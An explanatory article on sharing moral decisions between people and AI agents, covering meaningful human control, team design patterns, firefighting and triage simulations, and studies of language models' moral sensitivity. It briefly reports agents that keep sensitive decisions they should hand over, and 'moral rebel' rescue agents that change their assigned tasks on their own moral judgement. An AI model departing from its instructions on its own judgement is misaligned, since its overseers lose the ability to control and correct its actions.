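# Dynamic allocation of moral decisions between humans and artificial agents, and the risk of ethically undesirable choices

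## Moral decisions shared between people and machines

In dynamic allocation of moral decisions, an artificial agent working with people determines case by case which decisions to make itself and which to pass to a person. For example, when a robot searching a burning office building finds a critically injured victim, the robot or a person must then decide whether to send firefighters in. The firefighters may face heat above the safety limit, but the victim may die without them.

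Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, built a simulation around this decision and three others, modeled on how the Rotterdam Fire Brigade works with its firefighting robot. For the injured victim, the simulated agent computes a moral sensitivity score from the temperature, the distance between victim and fire, and the minutes left before the building collapses. If the score exceeds an allocation threshold, the agent passes the decision to its human supervisor. Otherwise it keeps the decision, though the supervisor can take it over. The score rises as time runs out, so the same decision may fall to the agent early in the fire and to the supervisor later.

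The supervisor and the agent form a human-agent team, which consists of one or more people and one or more artificial agents working on a shared task. A morally sensitive situation is one in which a decision can affect someone's welfare, rights or values. Read loosely, this definition covers nearly everything. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Misselhorn notes that even a robot vacuum cleaner faces a small moral question when a ladybird crosses its path. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, are suspicious of this breadth because if any potential for harm called for moral reasoning in the machine, phones, fridges and kettles would need it too. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), a group at Delft University of Technology and TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, treat moral sensitivity as a matter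 of degree. In *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, they call a situation morally sensitive when its moral side is weighty enough to require more deliberation than an ordinary choice. This is the reason for using a score and a threshold, since a simple yes-or-no test would include cases as minor as the ladybird.

An artificial moral agent is an artificial agent built to take moral considerations into account. It is "partial" if it can only recognise moral decisions or support people in making them, and "full" if it can also make them alone. Van der Waa and colleagues require a full agent to make a proper moral decision in any situation, and doubt that anyone will build one soon, if ever. The firefighting agent fits neither class well, because it decides some moral questions alone but nobody claims that it would decide all of them well.

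Such an agent also needs a source of values. Value elicitation means drawing out people's moral values and putting them into a form the agent can use. A team can do this once, in rounds, or continuously while the agent is running. Verhagen and colleagues did something close to value elicitation once, beforehand, by asking firefighters which features of a fire matter most and then surveying other people on how sensitive they found particular situations.

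### Fixed and dynamic division of work

Designers have mostly divided work between people and machines in advance. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, writing about air traffic control, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. The obvious use of such a list was to assign each function to whichever did it better. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying undersea vehicles, replaced the two categories with a ten-level scale, ranging from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it and controlling whether it reports back. Around the same time William Rouse proposed letting the division shift during the work, so that a computer could take on tasks when its operator had too many. In the TNO and Delft research, the division shifts according to moral sensitivity, alongside the time and information available.

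Surgery shows why a fixed division of decisions between humans and machines causes trouble. A bleeding vessel needs an immediate decision, while disinfecting a wound can wait. Van der Waa and colleagues also describe a brain operation in which continuing risks brain damage and stopping greatly shortens the patient's life expectancy. Leaving every decision to the surgeon may delay treatment of the bleeding, but leaving every decision to the robot means it also decides whether to continue the brain operation.

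Dynamic task allocation assigns decisions to the human or the agent during the work, according to the situation. It is meant to keep people answerable for the highly sensitive decisions and spare them the rest. The person is usually described as "on the loop", watching and stepping in when necessary, as opposed to "in the loop", approving everything the agent does, or "off the loop", taking no part. The risk is that the agent can choose badly when it allocates decisions. It has to make that choice repeatedly and in urgent situations, such as during a fire, whereas the designers of a fixed division make it once, with time to think.

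### Meaningful human control

Researchers in this field judge such arrangements by the standard of meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it stood for the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain responsible for them. Many states and scholars endorsed the principle before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) aimed to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

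Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the observation that a person's presence is not enough for control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has some causal influence over the result, but lacks the information and options needed to control it. For a better notion of control, they draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two philosophers of free will who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia defeats the first requirement, since an agoraphobic may know that he ought to go out and help someone in the street and still fail to go. Brainwashing defeats the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements from a single mind to a whole arrangement of people and machines, and call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing.

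Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. "Respond" has a precise sense here, which they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact only if two conditionals hold:

- if children were present, the system would indicate that they were;
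- if no children were present, it would not.

The system must also respond to the commander's relevant moral reasons, so that if those reasons had been different, it would have behaved differently. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but does not move when only the humidity changes.

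A good record does not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the case of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A firefighting agent could fail in the same way if, for example, its score depended on the thickness of the smoke because thick smoke and danger had always occurred together in its designers' examples.

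Tracing requires that the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects be traceable to at least one person who helps design it or works with it, and who has a proper technical and moral understanding of it. The term comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible because he chose to drink. With complex machinery, responsibility may trace back to someone other than the operator. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed to do their part, the responsibility for an accident can lie with them. In the burning building, the responsible person might be the supervisor, the officer who approved the threshold, or an engineer who is nowhere near the fire.

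The theory does not specify whose reasons the system must track. A system may sometimes fail to track its operator's reasons and still be under control, provided it sufficiently tracks those of designers, legislators or others along the chain. Verhagen and colleagues also report the criticism that "reasons" may mean either the considerations that actually motivate people or the ones that ought to, and that tracing alone should therefore determine who is responsible.

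The two conditions should prevent a responsibility gap, a harm that a system causes and for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Misselhorn, summarising Robert Sparrow's argument about war robots, says that such a gap arises when nobody programmed the harm on purpose, nobody could foresee it, and nobody had control over the machine once it was running.

### The wrong decider and the wrong decision

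Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, since people have bad goals too. So when a team shares moral decisions, the wrong party may decide, or the decision itself may be wrong. These two failures are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other.

In the following table, the injured victim's case is sensitive enough to be assigned to the supervisor. The details follow the simulation's rules, under which a crew can go in safely if the temperature is not above the safety limit or the agent has put out at least one of the big fires.

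| | Sound decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Right decider** | The agent passes the decision on. The supervisor waits until a big fire is out, then sends the crew in. | The agent passes the decision on. The supervisor sends the crew into excessive heat with every big fire still burning. |
| **Wrong decider** | The agent keeps the decision and nobody takes it back. It waits until a big fire is out, then sends the crew in. | The agent keeps the decision and nobody takes it back. It sends the crew into excessive heat with every big fire still burning. |

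Both cases in the bottom row are missed interventions, in which the agent kept a morally sensitive decision and the human did not take it back. The case on the left is awkward because the crew and the victim survive, so a log of outcomes would record a success. Someone who cares only about outcomes may see no error, or at most a warning about next time. But those who think a person ought to weigh a risk to firefighters' lives will say that the team has already failed, however well the agent chose.

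The top right case matters as much in practice. Passing a decision to a person does not by itself make the decision good, so a safeguard that only sends more decisions to people might not reduce the number of bad ones. The human can also be the wrong decider, as when a supervisor takes back a trivial decision and has less attention left for a grave one.

An ethically undesirable choice, as the term is used here, is a choice by the agent that breaks the applicable guidelines or the considered values of the people responsible for it. A choice can turn out badly without being ethically undesirable. For example, when the simulated agent finds a mildly injured victim in a burning office, someone must choose whether to put out the fire or evacuate the victim first. Extinguishing the fire first sometimes ends with iron falling from the roof and blocking the exit, and evacuating first sometimes lets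 the fire spread. Either choice may have been reasonable even if it led to one of these outcomes.

Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge in the ethics statement at the end of their paper that "dynamic task allocation could lead to artificial moral agents making ethically undesirable decisions." They believe that human involvement, and explanations of what a decision may lead to, can help reduce the risk. This belief concerns the right-hand column of the table, and their experiment was not designed to test it. Both of their agents followed firefighting guidelines as far as possible, and the researchers measured people's trust, agreement and control. They therefore learned very little about how often an agent would choose badly, though they learned a good deal about whether people take decisions back.

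### Whether to build artificial moral agents at all

One way to avoid the difficulty would be never to let a machine make a moral decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins come close to recommending this. They examine the reasons machine ethicists (researchers who study how to give machines ethical reasoning) have offered for building artificial moral agents, and reject them all.

Their central argument is that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. For example, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator makes every decision. They conclude that machines in such situations won't necessarily need morals. They treat preventing harm as a matter of safety, as with guards on lawnmowers and door sensors on lifts, so a harmless robot should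 be called safe rather than moral. They also object to the hope that machines would reason better than people about morality, because it presupposes a known standard of moral truth and because people who hand over their moral reasoning may lose the skill. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically, but would let academic research continue.

There is also a serious case for letting machines make moral decisions. Its boldest advocates expect machines to do better than people where people do worst. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that military robots would not rape or pillage, and a machine can also act in a fraction of a second, before a person could reach a conscious decision. Misselhorn replies that this idealises the technology and overlooks algorithmic bias, but she does not dismiss the whole project. Part of the disagreement is over what the term "artificial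 moral agent" means. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), a reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, applies the term both to machines designed to avoid unethical consequences and to machines designed to behave ethically. By that definition, the "safe robot" is already a moral agent of the first kind, and only the second kind remains in dispute.

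Misselhorn argues that moral machines are inevitable only if people choose to use autonomous technology in certain fields, so the debate should be about which fields. She finds a moratorium reasonable while the hard questions remain unanswered, but sees loopholes in it. For example, a carmaker could use technical settings to favour passengers over pedestrians without ever calling the result a moral agent. She would allow a care system that learns how its user weighs privacy against health risks, but would not let artificial systems decide about the life and death of humans. Under that rule, a person would always make the decision about the critically injured victim in the burning building, whatever the score.

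The TNO and Delft researchers accept that agents will face moral decisions and that full artificial moral agents are not yet possible. They conclude that partial moral agents should work in teams where people keep control. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that each morally weighty decision left to a machine still gives it part of a moral role. The disagreement then depends largely on whether some of these decisions cannot wait for a person. Corti's operator is already on the line and can decide. But a surgeon may not be able to take over from a robot before the patient has lost too much blood, and a robot that only reported the bleeding and waited would then do harm. A sceptic might still call stopping the bleeding a safety function, like the guard on the lawnmower, but that description is harder to accept when stopping the bleeding means damaging something else the patient needs.

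## Patterns for dividing the decisions

A moral decision involves more than making the choice. Suppose drones watch a public square for suspicious behavior. They can search the square, profile a person by classifying their appearance and movements, and warn that person. Profiling someone intrudes on their privacy, but leaving them alone may put others at risk. Before anyone can weigh privacy against safety, someone has to notice that a drone is about to profile a person and recognize that this is a moral matter. Whoever decides also needs to know what the drone has recorded, and may have only seconds to decide if the person is about to attack someone.

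Van der Waa and colleagues use surveillance drones as one of the two cases in their 2020 paper, alongside the surgical robot, and break the work into tasks:

- Moral supervision means noticing that a situation is morally sensitive. It includes recognising the situation, identifying what is morally at stake, and judging whether that is significant enough to need moral deliberation.
- Moral decision-making is the choice itself.
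- Explaining the moral context means giving others what they need to take part in the choice.
- A handover transfers the decision to the human, along with the information needed to make it, such as how far the task has progressed and what threats are present.
- Value elicitation supplies the agent with people's values.

Different parties can do these tasks. A drone may be able to detect that profiling raises a privacy question without being fit to answer it. Moral supervision also differs from ordinary supervision of the work. An operator who checks that a drone is searching the right street may overlook that it is filming through somebody's window.

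A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and agents divide work, and it includes the pattern's requirements, advantages and disadvantages. Van der Waa and colleagues give four patterns for moral decisions and draw each one as a strip of frames in which people and agents hold up blocks of work. Arrows between the frames show work being handed over, and a dashed arrow shows who starts the handover.

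| Pattern | Who supervises the ordinary work | Who notices moral sensitivity | Who explains the moral context | Who makes the moral decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | Human | Human | Nobody | Human |
| Supported | Nobody | Human | Agent | Human |
| Coactive | Nobody | Agent | Agent | Human and agent jointly |
| Autonomous | Nobody | Agent | Nobody | Agent |

### From human decisions to autonomous ones

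When the moral decision maker is human, an operator monitors the drones' video and intended actions, and takes over when a drone is about to do something morally sensitive. The operator must foresee these moments early enough to step in and must understand what is at stake. The drones need no moral competence, but they must be able to stop and resume at any point. Responsibility is clear in principle, because the operator answers for all the moral decisions, including any the operator misses.

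The weakness is the operator's attention. The operator loses track of what each drone is doing when there are too many, and gets distracted or drowsy when too little is happening. In both cases a drone may profile someone without anyone having treated this as a moral decision. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that the operator can then become an "ethical scapegoat". The term seems fair for someone who is responsible for twenty video streams but can follow only five.

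In the supported pattern, the human no longer supervises ordinary work and watches only for morally sensitive situations. Because the human then knows less about the situation, the agent explains it when the human interrupts. For example, a surgeon interrupts a robot to treat a complication, but the treatment might leave the patient with a lower quality of life than they had said they would accept. The robot repeats the patient's decision and explains how each option would affect their quality of life, so that the surgeon does not treat the complication by instinct. This requires a partial artificial moral agent, because the robot needs some model of moral values to select what to explain.

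That selection also creates a new risk. A surgeon who hears only the considerations the robot selects may lean towards one option without realising it, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result. The pattern may also save little attention. Van der Waa and colleagues concede that moral supervision alone may be as tiring as both kinds of supervision together, and an operator probably could not notice that a drone is about to profile the wrong person without following what the drone is doing.

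In the coactive pattern, the human operator is on standby and may be doing unrelated work while the drone carries out moral supervision itself. When the drone detects a sensitive situation, it calls the operator, hands over the decision, explains the moral context and supports the choice, for instance by ruling out options that conflict with its model of values or by suggesting ones that turned out well before. The operator doesn't have to stay alert for hours. But if the drone fails to detect a sensitive situation, nobody else will, because the operator cannot intervene in the drone's work. The operator also depends on the drone for nearly everything they know about the case, and the handover may take longer than the situation allows.

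Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), also at TNO, describe the same difficulty for a commander whose drones guard a small temporary military base. On a normal day the commander has little to do and knows little about their activity. When the drones report something unusual, the commander has to understand the situation and take charge as quickly as possible.

The autonomous pattern removes the handover between human and agent. Value elicitation gives the agent people's values, and the agent then identifies and makes every moral decision alone until someone repeats the elicitation. In principle, people can trace each decision back to a controlled procedure, but only if the procedure captured their values properly and the agent applies them faithfully. Van der Waa and colleagues doubt that anyone will build such an agent soon. They also warn that people's values may be impossible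 to elicit adequately, and that it is difficult to know when to repeat the procedure because values change. An error in the elicited values would also affect every decision that depends on them, with no operator to catch it.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) continues research on agents that act on moral considerations by themselves. It describes simulated rescue agents that can change their assigned task list during a mission, for example when they discover a nearby victim. Such an agent departs from its instructions on moral grounds, whereas a coactive agent would call a person.

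Across the four patterns, the less attention the human has to give, the more the decisions rely on the agent's grasp of morality. Failures typically come from tired operators in the pattern that requires the most human attention, and from inadequate models of human values in the one that requires the least.

### Dynamic task allocation

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes "dynamic task allocation", which differs from the four patterns because an agent sorts the decisions while a person checks the sorting. After value elicitation, the agent classifies each decision as it comes up, assigns the morally sensitive ones to the human and keeps the rest. It explains both the allocation and the decisions it intends to make, and the human can override the allocation at any time.

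In one example of hospital triage during a pandemic, two patients need intensive care but only one bed is free. The agent cannot decide who should get the bed, but it can identify the choice as morally sensitive, so it assigns both patients to the doctor and continues placing the other patients. If a third patient needs intensive care and there are still too few beds, the agent assigns that patient to the doctor as well.

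In this pattern, unlike the coactive one, the doctor can still take back a sensitive decision that the agent wrongly keeps. But the doctor must again supervise the agent, dividing their attention between their own patients and the agent's.

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) adapts the pattern for a firefighting robot and its operator, changing the requirements and disadvantages.

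| | 2021 version, for triage | 2024 version, for firefighting |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The agent's model of moral values is accurate enough to identify morally sensitive decisions. Explanations are accurate to the agent's reasoning. | The robot is sufficiently able to identify morally sensitive situations. Its explanations raise the operator's moral awareness. Its explanations do not bias the operator's decisions. |
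| Disadvantages | Humans do not make all decisions. Reviewing the allocation takes time. Interpreting explanations takes time. | The operator does not make all decisions. Interpreting explanations and allocations takes time. An operator with too much or too little to do may miss moral decisions, which the robot then makes. |

In 2021 an explanation had to be faithful to the agent's reasoning, but in 2024 it had to have the right effect on the person reading it, which is harder to achieve. An accurate explanation might not make the operator more aware that lives are at stake. One that does, for example by pointing to the victims, might also bias the operator towards a rescue. The requirements to raise awareness and to avoid bias therefore conflict to some extent.

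The disadvantage added in 2024 is the old weakness of the human moral decision maker, which returns because a person is supervising again. It also undermines one advantage that Verhagen and colleagues list, that the operator controls all morally sensitive decisions. This is true only if the robot never misclassifies a sensitive situation or the operator corrects it every time. In the 2021 version, the listed advantage was only that people would *feel* in control of these decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues saw the danger that people might feel in control because they can change the allocation, yet lack the time to do it accurately.

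### Recognising a moral decision and resolving it

Dynamic allocation is attractive largely because it seems to require the agent only to recognize moral decisions, not to resolve them. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that an agent can identify a moral decision if it has information about *when* values apply, for example that a choice may lead to someone's death. It does not need to represent *how* those values apply, such as whose life to save when saving everyone is impossible. They conclude that recognizing a moral decision requires "a less sophisticated model of moral values" than resolving it.

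The intensive care bed example makes this plausible. An agent can detect that two patients need the same bed without a theory of fair distribution, but it would need such a theory to choose between them.

But the 2020 breakdown of moral supervision gives some reason for doubt, because it includes judging whether the stakes are significant enough. A drone that flagged every passer-by on its video as a privacy problem would send everything to the operator, who would be no better off than before. To leave out minor cases, the drone needs some measure of how much privacy matters in one situation compared with another. Making that comparison may still be easier than deciding whether to profile someone, but it is a moral judgement.

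The 2021 triage simulation also does not show that an agent can recognise dilemmas with a simpler model of values than it would need to resolve them. The agent that allocated decisions used the same model as the agent that made every decision itself. Both scored patients by combining the severity of their symptoms with each participant's stated priorities on matters such as age and children. The agents differed when two patients had equal scores and only one bed was left. The allocating agent passed both patients to the human, and the autonomous agent gave the bed to the first. The allocating agent's test for a dilemma was also narrow. Taken as written, it would miss a case in which two patients' scores differed only because one of them had children, though many people would call that a dilemma too.

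### Where the person stands, and what can change

An operator who steers a firefighting robot by remote control is in the loop, one who overrules its route only when necessary is on the loop, and one who leaves it to make moral decisions alone is off the loop.

*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) points out a weakness in each position. A person in the loop slows the process down and may still lack the information or options to influence each decision. A person on the loop has to stay aware of the system and its surroundings, and will intervene too rarely if they trust the system too much or too often if they trust it too little. People off the loop gradually lose the skill and awareness they would need if the system failed.

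For this reason Methnani and colleagues recommend variable autonomy, in which a system's level of independence can change. Any such scheme has to settle what changes, who changes it, how, why and when. Verhagen and colleagues answer these questions for the firefighting robot:

- What changes is the robot's authority to make decisions. In other systems it might be the number of tasks or the access to information.
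- Both parties can change it, the robot by passing decisions on and the operator by taking them back.
- The change is a single step from the robot deciding to the human deciding, with nothing in between.
- The purpose is preventive, since the human should take over before the robot makes a moral decision.
- The change happens during the operation, as the moral sensitivity of the situation rises or falls.

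Verhagen and colleagues classify this arrangement as a person on the loop, but that term describes only the decisions the robot makes itself. The operator is in the loop for decisions the robot hands to them, and has to switch between the two roles many times during one fire.

### Who should allocate

The risk of bad allocation depends most on who starts a change in the level of autonomy. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2025) calls a system human-initiative if only people can change the level, AI-initiative if only the machine can, and mixed-initiative if both can.

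If the human allocates the decisions, the agent doesn't need a test for moral sensitivity, but the human needs enough information to know when to step in. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* develops one way to help human supervisors, in which the robot reports how competent it is at the task ahead. But competence at a task is a poor guide to the moral sensitivity of the decisions involved. A drone may be excellent at profiling people and report no difficulty, even where profiling them is wrong. People also make delegation errors that aren't visible until they have consequences. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, describes teams that delegate too little and waste what the AI could do, and teams that delegate too much and let unreviewed work through.

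If the agent allocates the decisions, people do not have to look for the sensitive cases, but someone must program the conditions that trigger a transfer. This is easier when the trigger is technical. For instance, Contreras and colleagues describe an excavator that plans its own digging and can ask an operator for help when its chance of success is low. Engineers can measure success at digging, but they have no similarly clear measure of moral sensitivity. The agent also cannot assume that the person will answer, as Methnani and colleagues note, so its designers must plan for unanswered requests.

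Some evidence favours allocation by agents. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports a finding by Hemmer and colleagues that delegation by an agent improved both task performance and people's satisfaction, whether or not they knew about it. This is encouraging for workload and results, but it provides little evidence about moral decisions, where it matters that people know which choices are theirs. The wider evidence is also limited. According to *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, but only a small subset involved structured delegation of the authority to decide.

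Dynamic task allocation is mixed-initiative, so a missed intervention requires errors by both the agent and the human. Whether this is safer than relying on either party alone depends on how well the human checks. In a hypothetical mission with 100 morally sensitive decisions, the agent wrongly keeps 10 and the operator takes back six of them, leaving four missed interventions. If the operator would have overlooked only four of the 100 without the agent's sorting, the scheme saves effort but does not improve safety. People may well check less carefully once an agent has marked a decision as routine.

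### Deciding before the mission

All of these schemes leave the moral decision until the situation arises. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of patterns for military teams that also allows for deciding beforehand. It distinguishes realtime control, exercised when the moral problem comes up, from prior control, exercised before it does.

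In one example, a surveillance drone flies low to inspect an area thoroughly, which intrudes on the privacy of any civilians there. Under real-time control, a person notices the civilians and decides whether to keep the drone low or send it higher. In a variant close to dynamic allocation, the drone detects that the situation is morally sensitive and leaves the decision to the person. Under prior control, the person forbids low flight over civilians before the mission, and the drone only follows that rule.

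Prior control gives people time to deliberate and avoids a hurried handover. But it also means deciding with less knowledge of the circumstances, so a sensible rule about altitude could stop a drone from finding an injured civilian. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore expect the best solution to be a combination, with people deciding as much as they can in advance and making late adjustments during the mission. The researchers had a further reason to favour prior control, because some of the soldiers who tried a simulated mission with robots did not want to keep control by answering constant requests for approval.

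It is not always clear, however, whether a person has decided in advance. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship leaves more undecided, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves even more. Van Diggelen and colleagues find no sharp boundary between carrying out a moral decision and making one. The same uncertainty applies to an allocation threshold. People set it beforehand, which is a form of prior control, but the agent's estimate of moral sensitivity determines which decisions fall below it.

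### Limits of the patterns

Van Diggelen and colleagues caution that a pattern can support meaningful human control but cannot guarantee it. The team or its organisation must also meet other conditions, such as making sure that a transfer surprises no one. The researchers think these conditions are not understood well enough.

Van der Waa and colleagues themselves have reservations about the method. Because patterns can contain other patterns, their number could grow too large. A designer could start from all the combinations and discard the unworkable ones, which is systematic but depends on choosing the right parts first. Starting from a practical problem and generalising its solution keeps the work manageable, but may overlook better solutions. A pattern could also become too general to describe any real problem, or people might only use it to structure discussions and never test it.

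A pattern also assigns responsibility within a team without settling who is legally responsible. It presupposes that a team of people and machines may divide moral decisions, so it is no help in arguing with critics such as van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who dispute this.

The most serious limitation is the lack of testing. Van der Waa and colleagues defined patterns as proven solutions to recurring problems, but they offered their own four as illustrations and left their evaluation to future research. The advantages and disadvantages in the 2021 paper were also hypotheses, which the researchers began to explore with seven health care professionals in a single simulated task.

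## How the agent recognises a morally sensitive situation

Dynamic allocation only works if the agent can tell which decisions are morally sensitive. In 2024, Verhagen and colleagues proposed using a questionnaire and crowdsourcing to give a firefighting robot this ability. They suggested the number of victims, the duration of the fire and the risk of collapse as possible predictors of moral sensitivity. Their 2025 experiment used the resulting four equations, each of which calculates a moral sensitivity score for one type of decision.

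### From a survey to a score

Verhagen and colleagues asked expert firefighters which features of a fire mattered most for each decision, and identified four candidate features per decision. They then wrote a survey that described each decision twice, with different values for the features. For example, the temperature was too high in one version of the rescue decision but not in the other. The 54 participants rated how morally sensitive each situation was, from 0 ("not morally sensitive") to 6 ("extremely morally sensitive"). The published questions do not define "morally sensitive", so participants had to decide for themselves what it meant.

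The researchers also asked participants what would have changed their rating. Someone who had rated a situation above 4, for instance, could alter its features until they would have rated it below 2. These answers probably supplied most of the 1,153 data points, because eight ratings from each of 54 people make only 432.

For each decision they fitted a linear regression, which finds the weights that bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the actual ones. The duration of the fire had no statistically significant effect, so they dropped it. The other features gave these four equations:

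| Decision | Starting value | What changes the score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to containing the fire | 0.37 (no victims, fire source known) | +3.74 if the number of victims is unknown, +4.63 if there is one, +4.65 if there are several; +0.002 per minute of resistance to collapse; +0.39 if the fire source is unknown |
| Extinguish or evacuate first | 2.20 (smoke spreading fast, fire source known) | +0.31 per victim; −0.41 if smoke spreads at normal speed, −2.22 if slowly; +1.73 if the fire source is unknown |
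| Send in firefighters to locate the fire source | 3.58 (no victims, temperature close to the safety threshold) | +2.27 if the number of victims is unclear, +3.76 if there is one, +3.26 if there are several; −0.020 per minute of resistance; −0.61 if the temperature is above the threshold, −1.48 if below |
| Send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim | 6.47 (temperature above the threshold, victim far from the fire source) | −0.050 per minute of resistance; −1.91 if the temperature is below the threshold; −0.48 if the victim is close to the fire source |

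Written out in full, the rescue equation is:

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the moral sensitivity score and R is the number of minutes the building can still resist collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the fire source and 0 if not.

Suppose the building has 40 minutes left, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source. Then M = 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. If the temperature were below the threshold, M would be 4.47 − 1.91 = 2.56. With an allocation threshold of 3.5, one of the two the researchers tried, the supervisor would decide in the first case and the agent in the second.

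The lower temperature reduces the score as much as an extra 38 minutes before collapse would. The effect is the same whether the building has five minutes left or fifty, because this kind of linear equation adds each feature's contribution separately. People may instead give heat much more weight when there is no time to wait for it to fall.

Some of the weights are odd. A victim close to the fire source lowers the rescue score by about half a point, although the fire is then more dangerous to both the victim and the crew. In the equation for locating the source, the score is highest when the temperature is close to the safety threshold and lower when it is clearly above. The raters may have been partly judging how difficult the choice was, since there is less to deliberate about when the heat is plainly too much for a crew. This would fit van der Waa and colleagues' definition, which ties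 moral sensitivity to the need for deliberation. But a decision with lives at stake could then get a lower score because the answer seems obvious.

The agent uses the equations only to grade four decisions that the researchers and firefighters had already identified as potentially moral. If the robot found a victim who refused to leave, no equation would apply, and the agent would have no score to compare with a threshold.

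### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

A fixed rule is simpler than a regression. The triage simulation by van der Waa and colleagues, for example, has a rule for patients with equal scores. A doctor can learn such a rule quickly and predict what the agent will do, but it does not apply when two patients' scores are almost equal.

Research on kidney allocation suggests a broader version. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature of a patient, such as years of life gained, and added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. People changed their answers more often when the two scores were close. A triage agent could therefore flag every pair of patients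 whose scores differ by less than a set margin. Someone would have to choose that margin, and the rule would detect only conflicts over a bed, not other moral problems such as a patient's refusal of intensive care.

A learned classifier is a model that learns to label new cases from a large set of labelled examples. Delphi, built by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, predicts people's moral judgements about situations described in text. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting judgements is different from moral reasoning. They compare such prediction to a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions, which would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. They also cite Albrecht and colleagues (2022), who found that language models did better than humans on ethics datasets but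 changed their verdicts when the researchers reworded a case without changing its moral content.

It would also be better to train the classifier on ratings of moral sensitivity than on verdicts, which are the wrong target for an agent that allocates decisions. Nearly everyone may agree on what to do in a grave case, so a classifier could confidently predict the verdict without indicating that the case was grave. The firefighting regressions predict moral sensitivity on a very small scale. A larger model could learn that heat matters more when time is short, but it would probably need far more data than 54 people can provide, and its users could no longer check it by reading a few weights.

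### Language models and cluttered cases

A language model can respond to a description that nobody anticipated, such as the victim who refuses to leave. But it is hard to know whether the model will pick out what matters morally when the description also contains many irrelevant details. Most tests don't check this, because they leave out the irrelevant details and use words like "steal" or "save" that signal what is at stake, a practice Kilov and colleagues call pre-highlighting.

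A 2025 study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. In the first experiment, the models and members of the public answered questions about 12 short cases from existing datasets. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs, without professional philosophers as a benchmark. Four models did significantly better than the public at identifying morally relevant features, and none did significantly worse. GPT-4o did best, with an estimated chance of about 58% of winning a comparison with a human answer.

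For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a result equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were closer to 50%. The other three models and a group of professional philosophers did not differ significantly from the public.

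The human standard was high because the researchers selected the best of several human answers to each case. The experiment does not show that clutter alone caused the decline, because the cases also lacked the loaded words and were new, so the models could not have seen them in training. Twelve cases about personal relationships are also limited evidence for conclusions about a fire or a hospital.

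Many of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion a year later. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 cases covering personal, professional and wider social settings. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, first on its own and then with an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history added, none of which should make a moral difference.

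The researchers checked whether the lists stayed the same when irrelevant details were added, because such details should not change what is morally relevant. They did not judge whether the lists were correct. They converted the features into vectors, rows of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated the similarity between them, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The clean and cluttered versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average. For comparison, each model's answers to unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller model, which the researchers expected to do badly, scored at or below 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

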